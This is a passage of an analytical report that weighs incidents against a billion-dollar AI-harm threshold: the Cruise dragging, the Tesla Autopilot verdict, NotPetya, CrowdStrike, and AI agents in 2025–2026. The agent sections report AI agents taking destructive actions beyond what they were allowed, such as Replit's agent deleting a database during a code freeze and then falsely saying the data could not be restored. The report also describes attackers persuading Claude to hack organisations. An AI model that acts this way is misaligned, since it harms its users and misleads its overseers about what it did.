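Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes.

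At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars crossed the junction. A woman had stepped onto the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The times below are calculated from Exponent's measurements and start when the Nissan hit her.

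| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking; the Cruise car is in the next lane, travelling at about 18 mph |
| 1.7 | She comes off the Nissan's roof |
| 2.1 | She lands face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| 2.6 | The Cruise car's software starts to brake and steer right |
| 2.9 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 4.7 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward with her underneath |
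| 8.7 | The software notices that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
| 11.7 | The car comes to rest |

Before the first impact, the software accurately tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it did not predict that either would enter the Cruise car's lane. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before the second impact because it had detected something in the way, but this slowed the car by only half a mile an hour.

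The dragging had a separate cause. After a collision, the software used its latest tracking data to work out which part of the car had been involved. The car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find a better place to stop.

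Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. It also thought that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian initially, and that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

Exponent's own figures give reason to question that second conclusion. At around 18 mph, the car covered roughly 77 feet between the two impacts. It needed about 24 feet to stop after hitting her, assuming it slowed at a steady rate. If it had begun braking equally hard within two seconds of the Nissan's impact, it could have stopped before reaching her. Software can react much faster than that, though a person startled by a crash in the next lane might need the full two seconds.

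### Why the crash passes on AI and autonomy

On the 737 MAX, MCAS applied written rules to false readings from a faulty sensor. Exponent found no hardware failure in the Cruise car. Its sensors worked, but its software misinterpreted their data, which is the kind of error that passes the system test. The software then applied the rule for side impacts as Cruise's engineers had intended, but using a wrong estimate of where the woman was.

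Some of the steps that failed may have been ordinary code rather than a learned model. Cruise redacted much of the technical detail in the public version of Exponent's report, and the visible parts describe a learned model only in the component that predicts how objects will move. This is a weak reason to exclude the case, because the driving system as a whole still inferred its actions from sensor data.

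Nobody approved the car's second movement, which lasted about seven seconds. Cruise staff in Arizona monitored the company's cars remotely, and one of them could "see and hear the bumps", according to notes from a later internal interview. Another noticed that the car was already pulling over.

The cause test needs more care because the Nissan's driver, who fled, was a but-for cause of everything that followed. The San Francisco police considered that driver "most at fault". If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped, the woman would still have been injured by the two collisions. Pulling over was a but-for cause only of the additional injuries from the dragging, and separating those from the collision injuries would require medical evidence.

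### What Cruise told regulators

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct this. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meetings with officials that morning.

Cruise met with the San Francisco mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is the federal vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. At each meeting, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and waited for questions without mentioning the dragging aloud. The officials asked none. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections had probably stopped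 them from seeing the video properly.

That afternoon, the video played without trouble for the city's police, fire and transport departments, and officials immediately asked about the dragging. Reporters saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash, although NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services in the state, accused Cruise of withholding the information for 15 days.

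Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them, noting that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). This admission against Cruise's own interest is better evidence of intent than the opinion of a law firm that Cruise had hired and that had not interviewed any of the regulators. It is not conclusive, because companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

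### From the suspension to GM's exit

The DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operations in its other cities within days, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles. It said a software update would have kept the car stationary after the collision. In December it cut its workforce by 24%.

The penalties were small by comparison:

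- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, under an agreement that also required regular reports on its operations, as NHTSA announced.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under its agreement with federal prosecutors, who put off prosecuting it for three years on condition that it improved its safety compliance.
- Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that could have led to a $1.5 million fine, as Fortune (2024) reported.

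On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work (GM, 2024). It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, but did not mention the crash.

### Three sums that are easy to confuse

The direct loss is the cost of the woman's injury, including medical care and lost earnings. As a rough comparison, the jury in the Tesla case set compensation for one death and one severe injury at about $130 million. Even if the woman's injury warranted the same compensation and the Cruise car had caused all of it, the loss would have been about an eighth of the billion-dollar threshold.

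The response to the crash cost more. GM (2025) reports a charge of $0.5 billion for its decision to stop funding robotaxis, and the two federal penalties added $2 million. The two $1 billion figures in press coverage are spending cuts, not losses. WardsAuto reports that GM cut its investment in Cruise by $1 billion after the crash, and GM said that leaving the business would reduce its spending by more than $1 billion a year.

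The third sum is what GM put into Cruise, and published figures differ. IoT World Today estimates that GM spent $10 billion on Cruise after buying it. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* says GM invested $2.4 billion, but that Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016. The $10 billion is therefore better described as accumulated losses than as GM's investment. None of these figures measures damage from the crash. The money paid for engineers, cars and testing, much of it before October 2023, and GM kept some of what it had bought, since it planned to use Cruise's technical team to develop driving systems for personal cars.

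Part of the cost of the response could still count as direct loss if the shutdown was meant to contain the harm. All 950 cars had the same flaw, and keeping them off the road until Cruise fixed it was a reasonable way to prevent a second dragging. This argument is stronger than the similar one for the 737 MAX, because Cruise's repair was a software update and did not take 20 months.

But Cruise was doing little business before the shutdown. It had earned less than $500 million in revenue since 2016, according to Silicon UK, so the fares it lost in the 14 months before GM's decision must have been well below that. Cruise's wages and rent during the shutdown were not an additional loss, because it would have paid them anyway.

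One could instead blame the crash for the loss of the whole business. Cruise lost its permit, its managers and its plans to expand because of it, and GM may have had reasons not to mention the crash in a press release. IoT World Today links GM's exit to a year of bad headlines and fines. But GM had been losing money on Cruise for years and waited more than a year after the crash to pull out.

Even if GM would have stayed without the crash, the case resembles that of the hypothetical board that closed a division it had long doubted. GM's choice explains most of the loss, and so do the choices of Cruise's managers, because the DMV complained largely about what they had left out. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". If the managers had given a frank account on the first morning, Cruise might have kept its permit, but it would probably still have had to pay for the recall,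 since the flaw was real.

### The Florida Autopilot crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and take over when necessary. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

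Tesla usually defended such cases by blaming the driver. This had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the Florida case was the first in which the victim was a third party, who had never agreed to rely on the system. The judge refused to dismiss the most important claims before trial because a reasonable jury could find that Autopilot was defective.

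In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The award against Tesla had two parts:

1. Compensation for the victims came to about $130 million in total, and Tesla's 33% share was about $43 million.
2. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and imposed them on Tesla alone.

Together these make $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

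Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the award. Its lawyers also argued that references to public statements by Elon Musk, its chief executive, had misled the jury. Bloom rejected the request in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* that business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that the verdict could discourage innovation.

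The three states' attorneys general also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that the trial court ignored a cap in Florida law, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage. Applying the cap to Tesla's $43 million share would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and the whole award to about $172 million.

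In September 2026 the victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness. The percentages could therefore still change or disappear.

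### What the 33% measures

The jury's figure is tempting to use because it looks like a measure of how much of the crash the AI system caused. OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* similarly classes the crash as an AI incident because the ruling "confirms the AI system's role", in an explanation labelled AI-generated.

However, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, not to Autopilot. A company's fault can include how it designed a product, what it warned drivers about and how it advertised. Those are human decisions, and the single percentage does not show how much each contributed. If Tesla had sold the same software with stricter warnings, a jury might have assigned it a smaller share for an identical crash.

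Shares of fault also work differently from but-for causes. Benavides Leon would have lived if Autopilot had stopped the car, and she would probably have lived if McGee had been watching the road. Each failure could be a but-for cause of the whole loss, whereas the jury's shares had to add up to 100%. Lawyers call this division of a loss apportionment, and its purpose is to decide who should pay.

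The crash is also a doubtful example of autonomous action. Tesla has argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. If so, McGee set the speed, and the system's part was mainly a failure to brake or to make him pay attention. The case for counting it is that McGee did not choose to hit the SUV, and a driver who is only supposed to supervise has not approved everything the car does.

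The loss is below $1 billion in any case. The $200 million in punitive damages is a transfer rather than a loss, and part of the roughly $130 million in compensation is for a death, which does not count toward the total.

One car can rarely destroy $1 billion of property, so an incident that large would probably involve many cars failing together. Suppose a faulty update had made all 950 recalled Cruise vehicles crash on the same morning. The crashes would count as one event because they shared a trigger, but they would have to average more than $1 million each in direct losses to reach $1 billion. If 100,000 cars crashed, an average of $10,000 each would be enough.

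## Software that spread without further human action: NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

Single software events have caused more than $1 billion of damage within hours. On 27 June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Both caused their damage without further human action after people released the software. Both pass the loss test, but neither involved an AI system. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case that is harder to classify, an attack that people launched and an AI agent carried out.

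### How NotPetya spread

The attackers began by taking control of the servers that sent out routine updates for M.E.Doc, an accounting program, and using them to install NotPetya on customers' computers. Nearly everyone who files taxes in Ukraine uses M.E.Doc, according to a Wired article quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Untold Story of Cyberattack NotPetya*.

From there it spread in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed, but many organisations had not installed the fix. It also collected log-in details from infected machines, which let it enter fully updated computers on the same network. According to a Columbia SIPA case study (2022), this second method is the reason NotPetya was so dangerous. An earlier program, WannaCry, had used the same flaw in May 2017, infecting up to 10,000 computers an hour and causing about $4 billion in losses.

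NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its purpose was to destroy data, and victims who paid could not recover their files. In February 2018 Britain and then the United States blamed the Russian military for the attack (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018).

### How firm is the $10 billion?

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, more than $10 billion, comes from an assessment that the White House does not appear to have published. Wired reported, in a passage reposted by Xanni (2018), that the figure was confirmed by Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack. The government's public statement referred only to "billions of dollars in damage", according to ITPro's *NotPetya ransomware*.

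Company accounts provide a partial check. Wired listed approximate losses for six of the largest corporate victims:

| Company | Loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, pharmaceuticals | $870 million |
| FedEx, mainly its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain, construction materials | $384 million |
| Maersk, shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez, snacks | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser, consumer goods | $129 million |
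| Total | $2.27 billion |

These six account for less than a quarter of the White House figure. The rest would have to come from smaller victims, Ukrainian organisations, and businesses that depended on the companies NotPetya hit.

Those dependent businesses may have lost the most. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that the attack's effect on customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold, with larger losses for customers that had few other suppliers. Multiplying the six companies' losses by four gives a total of $9 billion, or about $11 billion if the fourfold figure covers the customers alone. Both results are close to the White House estimate, but this may be a coincidence, since a company's reported loss is not the same as its fall in profits and the list omits many victims. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*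 (Roland, 2020) took its figure from the first draft of the study, which the economists later revised.

Axios cites the security company ESET's view that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but that percentage makes more sense as a share of infected computers. If 80% of the $10 billion in damage were in Ukraine, the country would have lost $8 billion, or about 7% of its economic output in 2017. That would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world, less than the six companies reported losing.

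The $10 billion figure is therefore plausible but far from exact. Whether the net loss reached $1 billion is easier to settle. Some of the six companies' losses were transfers, because rivals picked up cargo that Maersk could not carry. But even if nobody else lost anything, more than half of the six companies' losses would have to be transfers for the net loss to be below $1 billion.

### Maersk, Merck and the war exclusion

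Maersk said the attack cost it $200 million to $300 million in lost revenue and clean-up, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. It had to rebuild the servers that controlled access to its network. SmarterMSP reports that one usable backup survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Without it, the recovery would presumably have taken longer and cost more.

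NotPetya stopped production at Merck, which had to borrow HPV vaccine from the US government's emergency stockpile. Merck reported $300 million of losses for the third quarter of 2017 and expected a similar amount in the fourth. It later claimed about $1.4 billion in a lawsuit against its insurers. Merck had a reason to count every cost in that suit, but by that figure its losses alone passed the billion-dollar threshold.

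Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance that covered damage to data and software. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. In May 2023, with about $700 million still in dispute, an appeals court agreed that the exclusion did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with a military conflict. The parties settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case, and did not disclose the terms.

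The court ruled on what an insurance contract meant, not on whether anyone had intended the harm. The settlement did not reduce the total loss, because an insurance payment only transfers money from the insurer to the policyholder.

### The missing twenty-first value

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company regularly sends the sensor files of new detection rules. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike explains how one of these files crashed its customers' computers:

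1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. In tests and in the first rules that CrowdStrike released, the 21st field accepted anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that did require a particular value in the 21st field. Its checking program passed the file because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.
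4. The sensor looked for the 21st value, read computer memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

The sensor lacked a bounds check, a routine test that would have stopped it from looking up item 21 in a list of 20. CrowdStrike added one six days later. It had also sent the file to customers without a staged rollout, in which a company updates a small group of machines first and stops if they fail.

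CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one. About 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online by 29 July.

Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty file as "separate and distinct" from them. The mismatch and the missing check fully explain the crash, and engineers had written the rules in the file, so this account is credible even though CrowdStrike sells AI and has a reason not to blame it.

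An AI product can thus fail because of its ordinary code. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes a similar failure in November 2025 at Cloudflare, which manages web traffic. A small change made a configuration file for the company's bot-detection system larger than expected, and the file caused crashes across its network.

### How Parametrix reached $5.4 billion

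The best-known estimate of the CrowdStrike losses comes from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) covers the 500 largest American companies by revenue, except Microsoft, which was excluded because of its central part in the event. Parametrix estimated how many companies in each industry the outage had disrupted, 124 of the 499 in total, then calculated their direct losses using their annual revenue and its own model of past outages.

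Healthcare companies lost the most, $1.94 billion, followed by banks with $1.15 billion, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Six airlines lost about $860 million in total. The affected companies lost an average of $44 million each, as Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) correctly reports. Parametrix's press release describes this as the average "per Fortune 500 company", but the average across all 499 companies is about $11 million.

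Parametrix's estimate is probably too low for the world as a whole, because it left out foreign companies, smaller American ones and businesses whose suppliers had failed. Parametrix also published its figures on 24 July, when Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights.

The estimate could also be too high, because a model based on revenue can miss payments that a bank processes on Monday instead of Friday and purchases that shoppers make at another store when one is closed. These recoveries and transfers would have to remove more than 80% of the $5.4 billion to bring the net loss below the threshold, even if nobody outside the Fortune 500 had lost anything. That is unlikely, so the event very probably passes the loss test.

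### Why insurance covered so little

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It took that percentage from past studies, not from claims filed after the outage.

Cappelletti (2024), in *CrowdStrike Disruption*, explains why the share was likely to be small:

- Some cyber policies cover only malicious acts, and the CrowdStrike update was an accident.
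- Ordinary business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage.
- Companies must bear the first part of a loss themselves, and policies typically exclude the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption. CrowdStrike's solution was public within 12 hours.

Low policy limits also kept claims down at the largest companies. Gorelick (2024) reported that the insurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk-modelling company CyberCube likewise expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

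| Estimate for the CrowdStrike outage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix, direct loss | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft |
| Parametrix, insured loss | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | The insured part of the same losses |
| CyberCube, insured loss | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion | The cyber insurance market |
| Fitch, insured loss | "Mid-to-high single digit" billions | Insurers worldwide |

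CIO Dive reported the CyberCube figure, and Cappelletti reported the preliminary one from Fitch, a credit-rating agency. Fitch's range is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, even allowing for its wider coverage. If insurers worldwide owed $5 billion to $9 billion, and that was 10% to 20% of total losses (the share estimated for the Fortune 500), the outage would have cost between $25 billion and $90 billion. Either Fitch's early estimate was too high or the Fortune 500 percentage does not apply elsewhere.

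An incident with an insured total below $1 billion could therefore still meet the threshold. The largest number attached to the event is the $25 billion fall in CrowdStrike's market value over 11 days, reported in Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). That figure does not count because it is an equity loss.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta says the outage cost it more than $500 million, well over half of Parametrix's total for all six airlines. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United Airlines cancelled about 1,500. That difference is central to the dispute over who should pay. Computer Weekly reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their offers of help.

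Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 for claims including gross negligence, computer trespass and breach of contract. CrowdStrike argued that its liability was below $10 million, according to Cappelletti. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of Delta's claims but let most of the case continue. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike filed its accounts for the quarter ending in April 2026. AJC reported in June that they had sued each other. The US Department of Transportation has closed its investigation of Delta, finding that passengers received prompt refunds.

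CrowdStrike has mostly won the other lawsuits. A judge dismissed the shareholders' case in January 2026, and that judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. In May, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the passengers' case. One passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to hear it, according to *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026).

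CrowdStrike recorded about $196 million of expenses related to the incident between July 2024 and April 2026, after insurance. That is less than 4% of the estimated loss to the Fortune 500, so what the responsible company pays can be far less than the damage. Payments between companies also create a risk of counting the same loss twice. A cyber insurer has refused United's claim, saying third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

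If Delta's slow recovery was its own fault, some of its $500 million loss fails the cause test. But subtracting all of Delta's loss from Parametrix's total would still leave about $4.9 billion.

### How the two cases compare

| Test | NotPetya | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|
| System | Fails: the program followed written instructions | Fails: the sensor applied written rules |
| Autonomy | Fails: people launched it to do harm | Doubtful: people released the file, but nobody chose the crashes |
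| Event | Passes: one release through M.E.Doc | Passes: one file |
| Loss | Passes: several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion | Passes: about $5.4 billion for part of the economy |
| Cause | Passes | Passes for most of the loss |

The CrowdStrike incident is a weaker example of autonomy than the Knight Capital incident. Nobody saw Knight's orders before they went out, whereas CrowdStrike's staff released the file that caused the crashes, although they misunderstood what it would do.

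NotPetya's corporate losses are better seen as a kind of harm the attackers intended, even if they wanted to hurt Ukraine and not Merck. They built a program to destroy data and spread by itself, then released it without reliable limits. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes the attack as having "inadvertently spread beyond its original target". Someone could therefore argue that nobody intended most of the corporate losses, but misjudging how far the program would spread does not make the rest of the damage an accident.

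### When people launch the attack and AI carries it out

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its AI model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude then searched the targets' systems for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers succeeded in a few cases.

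Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some outside security researchers questioned how independently the AI had acted, because Anthropic published few technical details they could check.

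Anthropic gave no dollar figure for the damage, and losses from spying are hard to estimate because the victim still has the data. If the same kind of campaign had destroyed $2 billion of data, it would have passed the system test, since a model inferred what to do at each step. It would have failed the autonomy test because people intended the harm and approved some of the main steps, unlike the 2026 break-ins that no person ordered.

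California's SB 53 took effect after the campaign, but it would treat such a case differently. It covers a cyberattack by a frontier model if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, whether or not anyone meant harm. Human approval at four to six points is probably meaningful oversight, so the campaign might not qualify. If the group had instead given the model a general goal and left it alone, the same $2 billion loss probably would qualify. An attacker could therefore keep an incident outside this part of the law by supervising the AI system carefully.

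| Case | Working definition | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | No: no AI system, and people intended harm | No: no frontier model |
| CrowdStrike update | No: no AI system | No: no frontier model |
| Campaign like the one in 2025, with $2 billion of data destroyed | No: people intended harm | Doubtful: people approved important steps |
| Attackers give a frontier model a general goal, and it destroys $2 billion of data unsupervised | No: people intended harm | Yes |
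| Attackers tell a frontier model only to copy files, and it destroys $2 billion of data unsupervised | Possibly: nobody chose or intended the destruction | Probably |

There is a good argument for counting attacks that AI carries out. If one person with an AI agent can do what once required a team of skilled hackers, the agent may be the reason the attack happens. Excluding these attacks would omit much of the damage that AI makes possible, and the victims lose the same amount whatever the attackers planned.

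NotPetya caused perhaps $10 billion of damage without AI, so a large loss from an AI-run attack would not by itself show that the loss depended on AI. Investigators would also have to ask how much damage the attackers could have done with ordinary software. Counting such attacks together with accidents would combine two problems that need different remedies. Better testing might prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting a database by mistake, but it will not stop a government from attacking deliberately.

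## AI agents that damaged the companies using them, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted databases, interrupted a cloud service and ran up a large bill at companies using them. In each case a language model chose the actions and nobody intended the harm, so these cases come closer to the working definition than NotPetya or the CrowdStrike update, but their losses were tiny by comparison. Only one of the four main cases has a published cost, about $50,000, or one twenty-thousandth of a billion dollars.

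### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing a Replit coding agent that wrote and ran code from his plain-language instructions. The agent could also change the live database. It deleted that database during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

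The freeze was evidently just an instruction, because nothing blocked the command. Lemkin could have stopped the deletion if the agent had asked him first, and Replit could have prevented it by keeping the agent away from live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute what had happened, called it "unacceptable" and said the company was introducing automatic separation between test and live databases.

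The agent's own account of the incident is the least reliable one. When Lemkin questioned it, it produced text saying that it had panicked and that he could not restore the data. The important claim about the data was wrong, and he recovered it himself. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is just more output. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that still existed.

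Masad promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV, but neither man gave a dollar figure for the damage. Because Lemkin recovered the data, the direct loss was probably little more than the time he spent recovering it.

### Amazon's 13-hour interruption

A 13-hour outage in mid-December 2025 took down a system that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup in which the system ran).

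Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them. A second person normally has to approve such changes and could have stopped the deletion, but the engineers in this case did not need that approval. The engineer might also have stopped it, since Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error". It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions attached to an account, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said that the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon gave no cost, but it must have been small if that description is accurate.

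These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Amazon explained why Kiro was able to make the change, but did not deny in its statement that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon has not said that anyone approved the deletion itself, so the case probably passes the autonomy test. The misconfigured role is still a good reason to hold people partly responsible.

The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption, which three employees linked to another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Without a date, duration or named service, readers cannot tell how serious the incident was or whether the newspaper and Amazon were describing the same failure.

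After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring a colleague to review changes to live systems. If a reviewer had approved the same deletion, the case would have failed the autonomy test.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-software company, on 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it caused the deletion by misusing a root token, a digital key with very broad permissions.

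The same command deleted the backups, because Railway, the company hosting the data, stored them on the same volume as the data. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the whole sequence took nine seconds and the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't access it, and Railway could have required confirmation before a deletion or kept the backups elsewhere. Crane blamed Railway's security as well as the agent. Most of the public account comes from his post on X, and he had an interest in sharing the blame, but the basic facts are not in serious dispute.

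The OECD's entry on the case lists "significant data loss", including reservations and customer records. PocketOS later recovered the data, so the lasting loss was mainly the business that it and its customers lost during the outage, plus the cost of repair. No dollar figure is public.

### The accounting agent's bill

The $50,000 case comes from a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity business. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside software services in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). The loop also disrupted ongoing business transactions.

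*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) attributes further details to the same report. The agent was assigned to resolve discrepancies in the accounts of a global financial company, and it could read and change the company's billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help.

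Staff could have stopped it only if they had noticed within the hour. Churchill, whose business runs its own agents, recommends a spending limit that the system checks before every paid action. Such a limit would have worked here, whereas a warning on the next bill would have come too late. The limit might not have protected the transactions, because an agent can damage a database with very few calls.

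Nobody publicly disputes this account, but outsiders cannot check it because the company is unnamed. The bill is also an imperfect measure of the loss. Part of it was profit for the service providers, which is a transfer rather than a loss, and it leaves out the cost of the disrupted transactions, which is unknown and could have been larger.

### Larger losses

A case from autumn 2026 probably cost much more. The Swedish production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server, and shortly afterwards the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the agent had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had also failed.

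The raw footage survived, but hundreds of people will have to work on a new edit. The broadcaster, TV4, has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

TV4 blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware reports that TV4's investigation ruled out AI as the cause, while Digital Trends reports that the programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. The case fails the system test if an employee deleted the files, and the loss was far below the threshold even if the agent did. The new edit would cost $30 million if 500 people spent six months on it at a generous $10,000 a month each.

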